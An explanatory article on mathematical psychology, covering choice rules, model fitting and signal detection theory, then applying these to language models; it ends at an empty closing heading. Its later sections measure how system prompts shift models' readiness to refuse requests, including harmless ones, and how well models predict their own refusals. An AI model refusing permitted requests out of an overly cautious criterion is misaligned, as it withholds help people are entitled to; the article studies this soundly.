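# Mathematical psychology and neural networks: what signal detection, drift-diffusion and choice models can show

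## What is mathematical psychology, and what does it mean to model a mind with an equation?

Mathematical psychology is the branch of psychology that describes perception, memory, learning and choice with equations. Such an equation links something an experimenter controls, like the brightness of a light, to something the experimenter can record, like a "yes" or the time a person takes to say it. The link depends on a few quantities that nobody observes directly, such as how well the person tells a faint light from darkness. Researchers estimate these quantities, called latent parameters, from behaviour. They now fit the same equations to artificial neural networks, including the large language models behind chat programs. Psychologists had already argued over whether a good fit shows anything about how people reach their answers, and the same question applies to networks.

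### From Fechner to the diffusion model

The field's usual starting point is Gustav Fechner, a physicist in Leipzig who published *Elemente der Psychophysik* in 1860. Ernst Weber had found that the smallest difference a person can notice is a constant fraction of the stimulus. Someone who can just tell 102 grams from 100, for example, will need about 204 grams to notice a difference from 200. Fechner used this to derive a logarithmic scale of sensation. He also assumed that judgement contains random error, so the same weight feels a little heavier on one occasion than on another, and people put two nearly equal weights in the right order only some of the time. *Rediscovering the Past*, an article on Fechner's place in the field's history, credits him with the first theory to apply Gaussian (bell-shaped) error to human discrimination.

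In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone extended the idea to things with no physical scale, such as the seriousness of crimes, by inferring their scale values from how often people ranked one above another. Many new theories followed in the 1950s. William Estes treated learning as a random process in which, on each trial, the learner attaches a response to a sample of the elements in the situation. Wilson Tanner and John Swets used signal detection theory, from radar engineering, to separate an observer's ability from their willingness to say "yes". In 1959 Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what other options are available. In Roger Ratcliff's 1978 diffusion model, originally a model of recognition memory, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary, so the model predicts both the answer and the time it takes.

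In his 2002 *History* of the Society for Mathematical Psychology, Estes recalled that in the early 1950s one could almost count the field's North American members on one hand, leaving out the psychometricians, who build and analyse mental tests. By 1960 there were more than ten times as many, and the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology* followed in January 1964.

### Fitting a model

Myung (2003), in *Tutorial on maximum likelihood estimation*, defines a model as a family of probability distributions indexed by its parameters. Given values for those parameters, the model is a formula that assigns a probability to every possible response, and sometimes to its timing. Changing the values changes the probabilities.

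Suppose a person looks at two patches of light, says which is brighter, and does this ten times. Assume that each answer is correct with the same probability w, regardless of the other answers, like the toss of a biased coin. The person gets seven right. The probability of that result is

L(w) = 10!/(7! 3!) × w⁷ × (1 − w)³

If w were 0.2, the probability of seven correct answers in ten trials would be 0.0008. If the person were guessing, at w = 0.5, it would be 0.117. At w = 0.7 it is 0.267, the highest for any value of w. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the value that makes the observed data most probable, here 0.7. (The slope of the logarithm of L is 7/w − 3/(1 − w), which is zero at that point.) Most models have no such simple solution, so a computer adjusts the parameters in small steps that raise the likelihood. The search can stop at a local peak that isn't the highest, so careful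 researchers start it from several places. In this example, the data are less than half as probable under guessing as under the best estimate, but ten trials are too few to rule guessing out.

So far w only restates the proportion of correct answers. A psychological model says where w comes from. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, use a rule that is standard in studies of learning and choice. If options A and B have the values V(A) and V(B) for the chooser, then

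P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[V(A) − V(B)]))

The parameter β is called the "inverse temperature". When it is zero, choices are random, and when it is large, the chooser takes the more valuable option almost every time. Someone who picks A on 70% of trials when the values differ by 1 has a β of about 0.85. But if the values are also unknown, the data determine only the product of β and the difference in value. A difference of 2 with half the β predicts the same choices, so no number of further trials with the same pair can distinguish the two.

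The problem is easy to see in this formula, but usually not in bigger models. The standard check is parameter recovery, which means simulating choices from the model with known parameter values, fitting the model to those choices, and seeing whether the fit recovers the known values. Wilson and Collins did this 1,000 times for a simulated learner choosing between two slot machines, one paying out on 20% of plays and the other on 80%. The model had two parameters, β and a learning rate (how far each payout shifts the learner's estimate of a machine). The fits recovered both fairly well, but not across their full range. When β is very large, the learner almost always takes the machine it currently rates higher, so increasing β further has no detectable effect on its behaviour. In another simulation, the learner also had a slight preference for the left-hand machine. Fitting a model without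 this preference distorted the estimates of the other two parameters, because the fit treated the bias as noise. As Wilson and Collins stress, even perfect recovery is a best case, because the data came from the model being tested, which is never true of real behaviour.

Model comparison is the other half of the work. Myung's example is forgetting. In an experiment from 1961, people recalled 94% of items after one second and 16% after eighteen. One candidate formula has recall fall as a power of time, w₁t^(−w₂), and the other has it fall exponentially, w₁exp(−w₂t). The exponential curve fitted better. Both formulas have two parameters, so the contest was reasonably fair. Often it is not, because a model with more parameters will nearly always fit the data at hand more closely. In the limit, a "model" with one parameter for each choice the person made fits perfectly and predicts nothing. Researchers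 therefore test models on data they held back from the fitting, or they charge a price for each parameter. A common price list is the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

where k is the number of parameters, n the number of observations and L the highest likelihood the model can reach. The lowest score wins.

The model that wins a comparison may still be the wrong one. Wilson and Collins simulated five different slot-machine players and used BIC to identify which model had produced each set of choices. When the choices were noisy, BIC identified the most complex of the five only 30% of the time. They also describe an earlier case in which the better-fitting model is plainly worse. A simulated learner faced a task in which the good and bad options swapped places. Its choices were repetitive, so a model that only repeats past choices fitted them better than one that responds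 to reward. But when run on its own, the repeating model can't make the switch that the learner made, because it ignores reward. Wilson and Collins conclude that researchers should always run the winning model and check its behavior, however good its score.

### Measurement and process

A researcher might make either of two claims about a model that passes all of these checks. On the measurement reading, the fitted parameters only summarise behaviour. A β of 0.85, for example, describes how consistently someone picks the better option. On the process reading, the steps in the model occur in the system, so the person holds a value for each option and something in the brain compares them.

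Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, is an early and unusually frank statement of the measurement reading. Hoffman studied how clinicians turn test scores and symptoms into a diagnosis, and modelled the diagnosis as a weighted sum of the items of information. By "mental process" he meant only a functional relation that predicts the judgements, "a set of intervening variables, nothing more". One of his own examples shows why such modesty was wise. Take two items of information. The first correlates 0.4 with the clinician's judgements, the second does not correlate with them at all, and the two correlate 0.707 with each other. The best-fitting weights are then 0.80 and −0.57. These weights depend on nothing but the three correlations, so, as Hoffman pointed out, the second item would receive its −0.57 even if the clinician had never seen it. As a formula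 for predicting judgements this is fine. As a description of what the clinician took into account it would be false. (Hoffman's remedy was a different way of computing the weights, under which the second item gets zero.)

Many modellers want more from a model than Hoffman did. Myung describes the goal of modelling as deducing the form of the underlying process. Wilson and Collins call models "algorithmic hypotheses" and hold that if we take a model seriously, its hidden variables should have some representation in the mind and brain. This process reading needs evidence beyond a good fit to the data.

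The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that understanding an information-processing system means understanding it at three levels: the problem it solves (the computational level), the procedure it uses (the algorithmic level), and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure (the implementation level). Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, retell Marr's example of a cash register. The problem is addition, which by itself explains why the order of the items never changes the bill. The procedure might be adding decimal digits and carrying, or it might be binary arithmetic. The machinery might be gears or transistors. Two registers can agree on every bill but use different procedures and machinery, so a stack of receipts is good evidence about the problem they solve but poor evidence about how they solve it.

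Behaviour is not one of Marr's levels. Marr developed the scheme with Tomaso Poggio, who recalled that they first put the organism's behaviour at the top, until Marr insisted on replacing it with the computation. A formula that predicts behaviour is therefore not yet an explanation at any of the levels. The process reading places the formula at the level of procedure, while the measurement reading treats it only as a description of behaviour.

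### Neural networks as experimental subjects

A neural network computes by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using weights, which training has set, and the numbers that come out for a particular input are the network's activations. A language model is a network that works on text. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe the sequence. The model first breaks text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness"). It turns each token into a list of numbers and then revises these lists, layer after layer, in the light of the earlier text. A final layer gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, or logit, for how well it would come next. The softmax formula turns these scores, z, into probabilities:

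p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T)

T is the temperature. If only "left" and "right" were possible, with logits of 2 and 1, then "left" would have a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1. This rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 62% at a temperature of 2. The program draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

With two options, this is the same formula as the psychologists' choice rule, with β equal to 1/T. But a psychologist has to estimate β from a person's choices, whereas whoever runs a network sets T. A logit is also a score for a piece of text, and researchers have to show whether it measures anything like the value of an option.

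If a language model answers immediately, an experimenter with access to its logits can get the probability that it will answer "left" from a single run. But many recent models write out their reasoning first, and their answer depends on what they happened to write. The experimenter then has to run the model many times and count how often it answers "left", much as with a person.

Marr's top level looks easy to identify in a neural network, because the network's makers chose its training objective. A language model is first trained to predict the next token. Ku and colleagues describe a prediction that follows from this, that such models should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even when its frequency is irrelevant to the task. GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 and 17% of the time when there were 29,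 presumably because people write "30" more often.

Studying the lower levels requires tools that examine the inside of the network. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read some quantity from the activations, such as the positions of the pieces in a network trained on a board game. A successful probe shows that the information is present but, as Ku and colleagues point out, not that the network uses it. To show that, an experimenter needs to change an activation, perhaps by copying one in from a run on a different input, and see whether the answer changes as predicted.

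A neural network is an unusual subject for a psychologist. A person tires, improves with practice and remembers the last question, but a language model with fixed weights starts every new conversation in the same state, so earlier trials don't affect later ones unless the experimenter wants them to. An experimenter can also run millions of trials. At 70% correct, the standard error is about 14 percentage points with ten trials and less than half a point with ten thousand. *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (2026) describes artificial networks as "fully observable" and "fully malleable", and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists operations that no neuroscientist can perform on a brain, such as deleting a layer or swapping two of them. Studying behaviour is still useful, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends following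 the example of psychophysics by establishing precisely what a network does before looking for the mechanism.

Networks also have drawbacks as subjects. Their training data may include the experiment. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 matched people on published tests of whether one can track another person's false belief, which were probably in its training data, but scored about 10 percentage points below them on a newly written set of tasks about other people's mental states. Access can also be limited. Ku and colleagues note that the companies behind many of the leading systems do not release the weights, so outside researchers can often study only the systems' answers.

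## How does signal detection theory separate ability from willingness to say yes?

Suppose two people, Ada and Ben, listen for a faint tone in static. Half the trials contain a tone, and on every trial they answer "yes" or "no". Ben catches 93% of the tones and Ada 84%, but Ben also says "yes" on 31% of the trials with only static, while Ada does so on 16%. Ben's higher hit rate therefore doesn't show that he hears better, since someone who said "yes" every time would catch every tone. Signal detection theory uses both rates to estimate how well each person hears the tone and, separately, how willing each is to say "yes".

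### Evidence and a criterion

The theory assumes that each trial gives the observer a single number, the strength of the evidence for a signal. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of a foggy street where someone may be walking towards you. Footsteps, a smell of perfume and a vague outline combine into one number. Noise in the world and in the nervous system makes this number vary even when the situation doesn't. In the standard version of the theory, the evidence on noise trials, which have no signal, follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On signal trials it follows the same curve shifted up by d′ ("d prime"), the observer's sensitivity.

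The observer sets a criterion and says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds it. A "yes" to a signal is a hit and a "no" is a miss, while a "yes" to noise is a false alarm and a "no" is a correct rejection. The hit rate, H, is the share of the signal curve above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of the noise curve above it. Lowering the criterion raises both rates.

To work back from the rates, let z(p) be the point on the standard normal distribution with a proportion p below it, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If the criterion is k units above the noise mean, then z(F) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other removes k:

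d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The criterion's distance from the midpoint between the two curves is called c. When c is zero, the observer misses signals as often as they raise false alarms. A negative c means more "yes" answers.

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.994 | −0.994 | 1.99 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.93 | 0.31 | 1.476 | −0.496 | 1.97 | −0.49 |

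So Ada and Ben hear the tone about equally well, but Ben says "yes" on weaker evidence. Percentage correct would have put Ada ahead, 84% to 81%.

Vuorre (2017), in *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package*, makes the same calculation for a memory experiment in which 48 people studied a list of words and then judged whether test words were old or new. One person recognised 79% of the studied words and another recognised 77%. But the first also called more of the new words old (33% against 27%), and so had a lower d′ (1.25 against 1.37).

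Authors define c differently, so readers need to check which definition a paper uses. Vuorre notes that some leave out the minus sign, and Landy measures the criterion from the noise mean instead of the midpoint. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite z-scores, so researchers commonly add half a trial to each of the four counts. In Landy's example, with 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 noise trials, this changes d′ only from 1.17 to 1.15.

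### The best criterion

Whether Ben's policy is a mistake depends on how common tones are and what each kind of error costs. Given evidence x, measured from the noise mean, the observer can ask how much more probable x is on a signal trial than on a noise trial. That ratio is exp(d′x − d′²/2), which rises steadily with x, so a cutoff on the ratio is equivalent to a cutoff on the evidence. An observer who wants the highest average payoff should say "yes" when the ratio exceeds

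β = [P(noise)/P(signal)] × [V(correct rejection) − V(false alarm)] / [V(hit) − V(miss)]

where V is the value of each outcome to the observer. (This β has nothing to do with the inverse temperature of the choice rule.) The matching criterion is c = ln(β)/d′. When signals and noise are equally common and the payoffs are symmetrical, β is 1 and the best c is 0, which is Ada's. Ben's criterion would be the best one if about 72% of the trials contained a tone, or if getting the tone trials right were worth about 2.6 times as much as getting the static trials right.

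When signals are rare, the best criterion can make an observer look poor at detecting them. Suppose an observer has a d′ of 2, a signal appears on one trial in ten, and both kinds of error are equally bad. The best c is then about 1.1, where the observer misses 54% of the signals but is right on 93% of trials, compared with 84% at a c of 0. Landy points out that airport baggage screeners face a conflict because the rarity of bombs favors a high criterion, while the disaster of missing one favors a low criterion. In the example above, these two considerations would cancel, making the best c 0, if getting a signal right were worth nine times as much as getting noise right.

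People move their criterion in the right direction when base rates or payoffs change, but typically not far enough. Landy reports two explanations for this "conservatism". People may work with distorted probabilities, or the noise may not follow a normal distribution, in which case the smaller shift could be the best one. In the ideal case, the effects of base rates and payoffs on the criterion add together, but in at least one experiment they did not. The criterion also drifts within a block of trials. So c is useful for describing how an observer behaved, but the formula for the best criterion is a poor guide to where people will put theirs.

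### The ROC curve

The hit rate and false-alarm rate from a single condition can't test the theory, because it has two parameters and so fits any pair of rates perfectly. To test it, an experimenter has to get the same observer to use several criteria, by asking for more or less caution or by changing the base rates or payoffs. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for each criterion gives the ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar). The standard theory predicts a smooth, bowed curve from the bottom left corner to the top right, or a straight diagonal if d′ is 0. Sensitivity determines which curve the observer is on, and the observer's position along it depends on the criterion. Ada and Ben are at different points on almost the same curve.

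The area under the curve runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect performance. It also equals the proportion of correct answers in a forced-choice task, where the observer gets one signal and one noise sample and picks the signal. This is because the area averages, over all values of the signal evidence, the chance that the noise evidence is lower. With two equal normal distributions, the area is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ converts a z-score to a proportion. For Ada this gives 0.92, so she should do better picking between two sounds than judging one at a time.

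The equality holds for distributions of any shape, so researchers can also use the area on recordings from the brain. Landy describes how William Newsome and colleagues recorded from single neurons in monkeys that were judging which way a cloud of dots was moving. They used the area to compare a neuron's spike counts for the two directions, which showed how well an ideal observer could judge the direction from that neuron alone. They also sorted the spike counts by the monkey's answer on trials where the dots moved at random. The area then measured how well the neuron predicted the choice when the stimulus contained no information. The spike counts are a candidate for the evidence that researchers can only assume in a listening experiment.

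Testing many criteria in separate blocks is slow, so most experimenters ask for confidence ratings instead. On a five-point scale from "sure no" to "sure yes", the experimenter can count only the top rating as a "yes", then the top two, then the top three, then the top four. Each way of counting gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, so a single block gives four points on the curve. The method assumes that people choose their ratings by applying a series of cutoffs to the same evidence that decides their yes-or-no answer.

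### Unequal variances

If both rates are converted to z-scores, the standard theory predicts a straight line with a slope of 1, z(H) = d′ + z(F). Now let the signal distribution have its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, with the noise still at 0 and 1. The line becomes

z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ)z(F)

The slope of this z-ROC is therefore the noise standard deviation divided by the signal standard deviation. A slope below 1 means the evidence varies more on signal trials than on noise trials.

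In recognition memory, where old words are the signal, slopes vary a good deal between conditions, but Ashby (2024) gives about 0.8 as the usual representative value. A slope of 0.8 means that the distribution for old words is 25% wider than the one for new words. The *Stage 2 Registered Report* on metacognitive asymmetries in vision found a median slope of 0.86 in a visual detection experiment. Chen, Heathcote and colleagues (2023), in *Greater target or lure variability*, describe the wider distribution for old items as nearly universal, though they cite a short-term memory task and an eyewitness study that found the opposite. The slope can also depend on the question people are asked. In *Memory's double take* (2026), a study of visual working memory, the average slope was 1.55 when people had to detect any difference between two displays and 0.70 when they had to detect any sameness.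 Researchers have not settled why old words vary more. One idea is that studying a list strengthens some words more than others, but Spanton and Berry (2020), in *The unequal variance signal-detection model of recognition memory*, noted that nobody had yet verified a psychological explanation.

With these slopes, d′ changes with the criterion, so it no longer separates ability from willingness to say yes. Suppose an observer's z-ROC is z(H) = 1.2 + 0.6z(F). With a strict criterion, at z(F) = −2, the observer has 2% false alarms and 50% hits, and the usual formula gives a d′ of 2.0. If the observer relaxes the criterion to z(F) = 0, false alarms rise to 50% and hits to 88%, and the formula gives 1.2. Comparing the two values would suggest that the observer had lost 40% of their sensitivity, when only the criterion had moved.

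A measure that allows for the slope, s, is

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

For this observer it is 1.46 at both points. Its drawback is that it requires an estimate of the slope, which takes several points on the curve and, in practice, means collecting confidence ratings.

Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, simulated experiments comparing two conditions with identical sensitivity and different criteria. A sound measure should differ significantly between the conditions in about 5% of these experiments, by chance. With a slope of 0.8, 100 participants and 256 trials per condition, d′ differed significantly in 100%. Larger experiments had higher false-positive rates because they measured the spurious difference more precisely, so a false result of this kind would replicate every time. With normal distributions,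 the rate for d_a stayed near 5% in most simulations, though it reached about 10% with 100 participants and only 64 trials. Even the area under the curve gave too many false positives when the criteria were far apart. Researchers usually compute it by joining the observed points with straight lines, which underestimates the true area by an amount that depends on where the points fall.

### Threshold models

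Signal detection theory takes evidence to be a matter of degree. In a threshold model there are only a few distinct states. The best-known example in memory research is the two-high-threshold model. A person shown an old word either detects that it is old or detects nothing and guesses. A person shown a new word either detects that it is new or, again, guesses. If detection has the same probability p for both kinds of word, and g is the probability of guessing "old", then

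H = p + (1 − p)g

F = (1 − p)g

As g varies, these equations trace a straight line on the ROC plot. H − F, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, always equals p, so it is the right measure of ability under this model. By that measure Ada scores 0.68 and Ben 0.62, so Ada is the better listener. Whether the two differ in ability depends on which model is true. Researchers often choose between the models without noticing. Levi and colleagues reviewed 253 articles on recognition memory and found that H − F and percentage correct, which both rest on the threshold model, made up 24% of the measures used.

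Most ROC curves from visual experiments bend, and according to *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness*, this convinced generations of psychophysicists to prefer signal detection theory. Memory curves from confidence ratings bend too, but a threshold model can also produce a bend in ratings. Suppose people who detect an old word answer "sure old" 70% of the time and "probably old" the rest. Counting only "sure old" as a "yes" then loses some of the detected words, which pulls the leftmost point below the straight line the model otherwise predicts, so the points form a rough curve. Low-threshold models, in which noise sometimes triggers the "detect" state, predict two straight segments with a corner, and with only four or five points that can be hard to tell from a smooth curve. Kellen, Erdfelder and colleagues (2016) complained that the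 debate about memory had ignored these models.

Better tests use predictions that don't depend on how people use the rating scale. The psychologist David Kellen has published results supporting each model. One test, which the University of Basel describes in a research notice, used only the confidence ratings for studied words that people failed to recognise. Under the two-high-threshold model, people did not detect these words, so their ratings are guesses and should be the same however well they had studied the word. Under signal detection theory, the evidence for a well-studied word should tend to fall only just short of the criterion, so people should be less sure that it is new. The result favoured the threshold model. Yet when people rank several items by how likely they are to be old, their rankings look graded, and *Stimulus Effects and the Mediation of Recognition Memory* describes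 the evidence as mixed and suggests that the better model may depend on the task. In *Testing the foundations of signal detection theory in recognition memory*, Kellen, Winiger and colleagues (2021) derived testable consequences from five core properties of the theory, including the absence of a threshold, and ran an experiment for each. They concluded that the theory has a strong empirical foundation.

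For perception, the simple high-threshold model seems wrong. For memory, graded evidence seems more likely, but no single version of it fits all the data. Kellen examined how signal detection models fit 883 individual memory curves and found systematic errors in every model. One was a hybrid in which people recollect some items outright and judge the rest by graded familiarity. For some parameter values, its curves are almost indistinguishable from those of the unequal-variance model. The choice of model matters in practice. Levi and colleagues describe an exercise in which memory experts received blinded data from seven experiments and had to say whether sensitivity, bias, both or neither had changed. The experts' conclusions were highly inconsistent.

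### Confidence and meta-d′

People can often tell when they are likely to be wrong, and psychologists want to measure how well they do this. Here too, ability can be confused with policy, because some people give high confidence ratings whatever they know. Task difficulty also affects the measurement, because strong evidence makes it easier for people to tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

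In 2012, Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a solution called meta-d′. They add a confidence criterion on each side of the main one, and the observer reports high confidence when the evidence lies beyond either of them. Given an observer's d′ and c, the theory then predicts how well confidence should separate right answers from wrong ones. To find meta-d′, researchers work backwards from the confidence ratings. *Measuring the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026), which applies the method to language models, describes meta-d′ as the d′ that an ideal observer would need to generate the observed ratings. Someone with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.5 has a meta-d′/d′ ratio of 0.75. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answer, and a lower ratio means that some of it was lost. The ratio can exceed 1 if more evidence arrives between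 the answer and the rating.

The ratio meta-d′/d′ appears to depend slightly on how hard the task is, although researchers have often assumed that it does not. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, checked this and other properties for 17 measures, using six existing datasets. Meta-d′ rose by about 2.5 standard deviations from the hardest condition to the easiest. Dividing by d′ removed most of this effect but slightly overcorrected, so the ratio fell by 0.18. The ratio also rose somewhat when Rahnev recoded the ratings to make people look more confident.

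The ratio's poor reliability is a bigger problem for comparing individuals. When the same people were tested on different days, its reliability was 0.16 with 50 trials and only 0.42 with 400, on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Measuring metacognitive performance* had also found poor reliability at standard trial numbers. Within a single dataset, though, estimates from odd and even trials agreed well once there were at least 100 trials. Rahnev therefore considers reliability less of a problem for experiments that compare conditions within the same person, and recommends very large samples for studies that correlate the ratio with a stable trait such as brain structure.

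## What has signal detection theory shown about language models?

A researcher who applies signal detection theory to a language model must decide what counts as a signal and which outputs count as "yes". Some researchers also record a number to represent the evidence, such as the probability the model gave to its answer, which lets them plot a full ROC curve. The others have only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate for each condition. The main studies, all from 2026, made these choices as follows.

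| Question | Signal | "Yes" | Recorded evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model refuse the right requests? | an unsafe request | a refusal | none |
| Does the model give its right answers a higher probability? | a right answer | a probability above a cutoff | average log-probability of the answer's tokens |
| Does the model know when it is right? | a right answer | a high confidence rating | the rating, from 1 to 5 |
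| Can the model predict its own refusals? | a request it goes on to refuse | a prediction of refusal | none |
| Does the model notice a change to its activations? | a concept that researchers have injected | a claim to notice something | usually none |

### Refusals

Most chat programs put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's messages. If a new system prompt makes a model refuse dangerous requests more often, the model may have become better at telling them from harmless ones, or it may just refuse all kinds of requests more often.

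*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 72 system prompts on 13 models. The prompts came in eight families, each with a priority such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. Within each family, the vague prompts only named the priority, the explicit ones added conditions, and the most detailed also gave a default for doubtful cases. Ten of the models answered the same 850 requests, of which 600 were unsafe.

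The prompts mainly changed the criterion, which averaged 0.30 under the refusing prompts and 0.55 under the answering prompts, and was lower under the refusing prompts for all 13 models. Sensitivity (d′) changed less, and the direction varied by model. The largest reported gap was between 2.46 with the answering prompts and 2.25 with prompts to rely on evidence. Partial η² is the share of variation a factor explains after excluding what the other factors explain. For the family of prompt, it was 0.286 for the criterion and 0.080 for d′. More detailed wording also made the models readier to refuse (the criterion fell from 0.51 to 0.36), while d′ stayed at about 2.4. The choice of model had a partial η² of 0.914 for d′, so a developer who wants better discrimination would do better to change the model than the prompt.

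Gupta and Tanwisuth used the equal-variance formulas, so even the small differences in d′ might be a side effect of the moving criterion. They did not check this, but their averages allow a rough calculation. If the z-ROC has a slope of s, a criterion shift of Δc changes the computed d′ by

Δd′ = Δc × 2(1 − s)/(1 + s)

The largest criterion shift between any two families was 0.25. With a slope of 0.8, the usual figure for human memory, this would change d′ by 0.06, and with a slope of 0.6 by 0.13. A d′ gap of 0.21 would need a slope of about 0.4. Detailed wording also lowered the criterion, which should lower d′ if the slope is below 1, but d′ rose slightly. Unequal variances therefore probably explain only part of the difference between families. Nobody has measured the slope for refusals. Measuring it would require graded responses instead of a plain refusal or answer.

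The three frontier models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, to save money. The 28 requests shared by all 13 models include only eight unsafe ones, so each of those accounts for an eighth of the hit rate. The main result still holds on those 28 requests, with a partial η² of 0.215 for the criterion and 0.060 for d′. But the d′ values for individual frontier models, such as 4.08 for Gemini and 2.88 for Claude, are based on too few requests to rank the models.

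The definition of a refusal is a bigger problem. A small language model sorted the replies without seeing the requests, and only an outright refusal counted as "yes". A reply that declined a dangerous request but offered a safe alternative counted as a miss, just like full compliance. In a check of 105 replies, the automatic labels matched 18 of the 21 that a human rater called refusals, but only 5 of the 27 that the rater called safe help. The criterion in this study therefore partly measures how bluntly a model declines.

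### Temperature

Temperature seems a natural way to move a criterion, because it leaves the logits unchanged and affects only how strongly the program favours the highest ones. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) preregistered the prediction that temperature would move the criterion without changing sensitivity. Three small models each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, which gave 168,000 trials. Two were instruct models, trained to follow instructions, and the third was a base model, trained only to predict text.

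The prediction failed. The criterion moved, but the area under the ROC curve also rose with temperature in every model, which means the models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better. For the base model, the area rose from 0.75 at a temperature of 0.1 to 0.86 at a temperature of 2, while the share of right answers fell from 59% to 34%.

Temperature changes the model's answers, which are the things being judged, whereas a listener's criterion doesn't change the tone in a listening experiment. At high temperatures, the program draws more improbable tokens, and the resulting answers are often wrong and easy to recognise by their low probability. These added errors are a more likely reason for the larger area than the wider spread of log-probabilities that Cacioli proposes. The area depends only on the order of the evidence, so stretching the scale can't increase it.

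The slope of the z-ROC was below 1 in all 42 conditions, which means that right answers varied more in probability than wrong ones. The slope was between about 0.5 and 0.65 for the instruct models and about 0.8 for the base model. Slopes of 0.5 or 0.6 make the equal-variance d′ a poor measure for this kind of evidence. Cacioli suggests that right answers vary more because a model has learned some facts thoroughly and others barely, while its wrong answers cluster in between.

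The study's measurements have two problems. First, a human check showed that the automatic scoring missed 30.1% of correct answers, mostly because they used an unlisted name or too many words. Cacioli argues that this affects every temperature equally, since the same questions produce the same wordy answers, but that is hard to reconcile with the main finding that temperature changes the answers. Second, an answer's probability also depends on how natural its wording is. When Cacioli had the models score the correct answers on the official list, these were usually no more probable than the models' own errors, so sensitivity was about zero. Sensitivity was 1.7 to 3.4 when the same correct answers were compared with random wrong answers.

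Cacioli also tried system prompts that encouraged bold or cautious answers. The cautious prompt moved the criterion by at most 0.11 and lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. Prompts that reliably change how often a model refuses may therefore have little effect on its criterion on factual questions.

### Confidence and self-prediction

Servajean and Servajean measured meta-d′, the sensitivity of the confidence ratings, in three models from 2025. The models classified sentences by whether they were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted. The first task had 20,000 trials and the others had 10,000 each, enough to avoid the unreliability of the ratio meta-d′/d′ in short human experiments. Each cell gives d′, meta-d′ and their ratio.

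| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium-2508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 3.24, 2.77, 0.86 | 3.24, 2.25, 0.69 | 3.27, 2.94, 0.90 |
| Speech or writing | 2.31, 2.00, 0.87 | 2.52, 1.65, 0.65 | 2.30, 1.77, 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | 2.84, 2.35, 0.83 | 1.26, 0.89, 0.71 | 1.24, 0.86, 0.69 |

All nine ratios are below 1, so the ratings always lost some of the evidence. On the first task, the three models were equally good at the judgement itself, but DeepSeek's ratings lost about twice as much as GPT-5's. On the missing "the" task, GPT-5's meta-d′ was more than two and a half times DeepSeek's, mostly because GPT-5 was better at the task, so meta-d′ alone would exaggerate the difference in self-knowledge. The ratios were 0.83 for GPT-5 and 0.71 for DeepSeek, and the statistical test was inconclusive about whether that difference was large enough to matter.

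The comparison between models isn't quite fair, because GPT-5 reasoned before answering while DeepSeek ran with its reasoning switched off. Mistral used almost exclusively two of the five confidence ratings on the missing "the", so its ratio there is uncertain (0.58 to 0.81).

A model's confidence can also be about its own future behavior. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then made the request in a new conversation. The 300 requests ranged from harmless to plainly harmful, and each came in three wordings. The d′ values ranged from 2.40 for GPT-5.2 to 3.51 for Claude Sonnet 4. Llama 3.1 405B had a d′ of 3.29, but its predictions were right only 80% of the time, compared with 89% for GPT-5.2. This was because Llama predicted too many refusals (its criterion was −0.86). It was right about 99% of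 the time for requests it nearly always refused, and 69% of the time for those it nearly always answered.

Gondil reports that d′ fell by 40% to 75% for requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Almost no requests had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, which Gondil takes as a sign that truly ambiguous cases are rare. The study's design partly explains both results. With three wordings, a model can refuse a request zero, one, two or three times, so the refusal rate can almost never be near 50%. And if a model refuses one wording in three, a prediction that ignores the wording can be right at most two times in three, however accurately the model estimates how often it refuses. The models scored between 56% and 79% on these requests.

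### Risk and base rates

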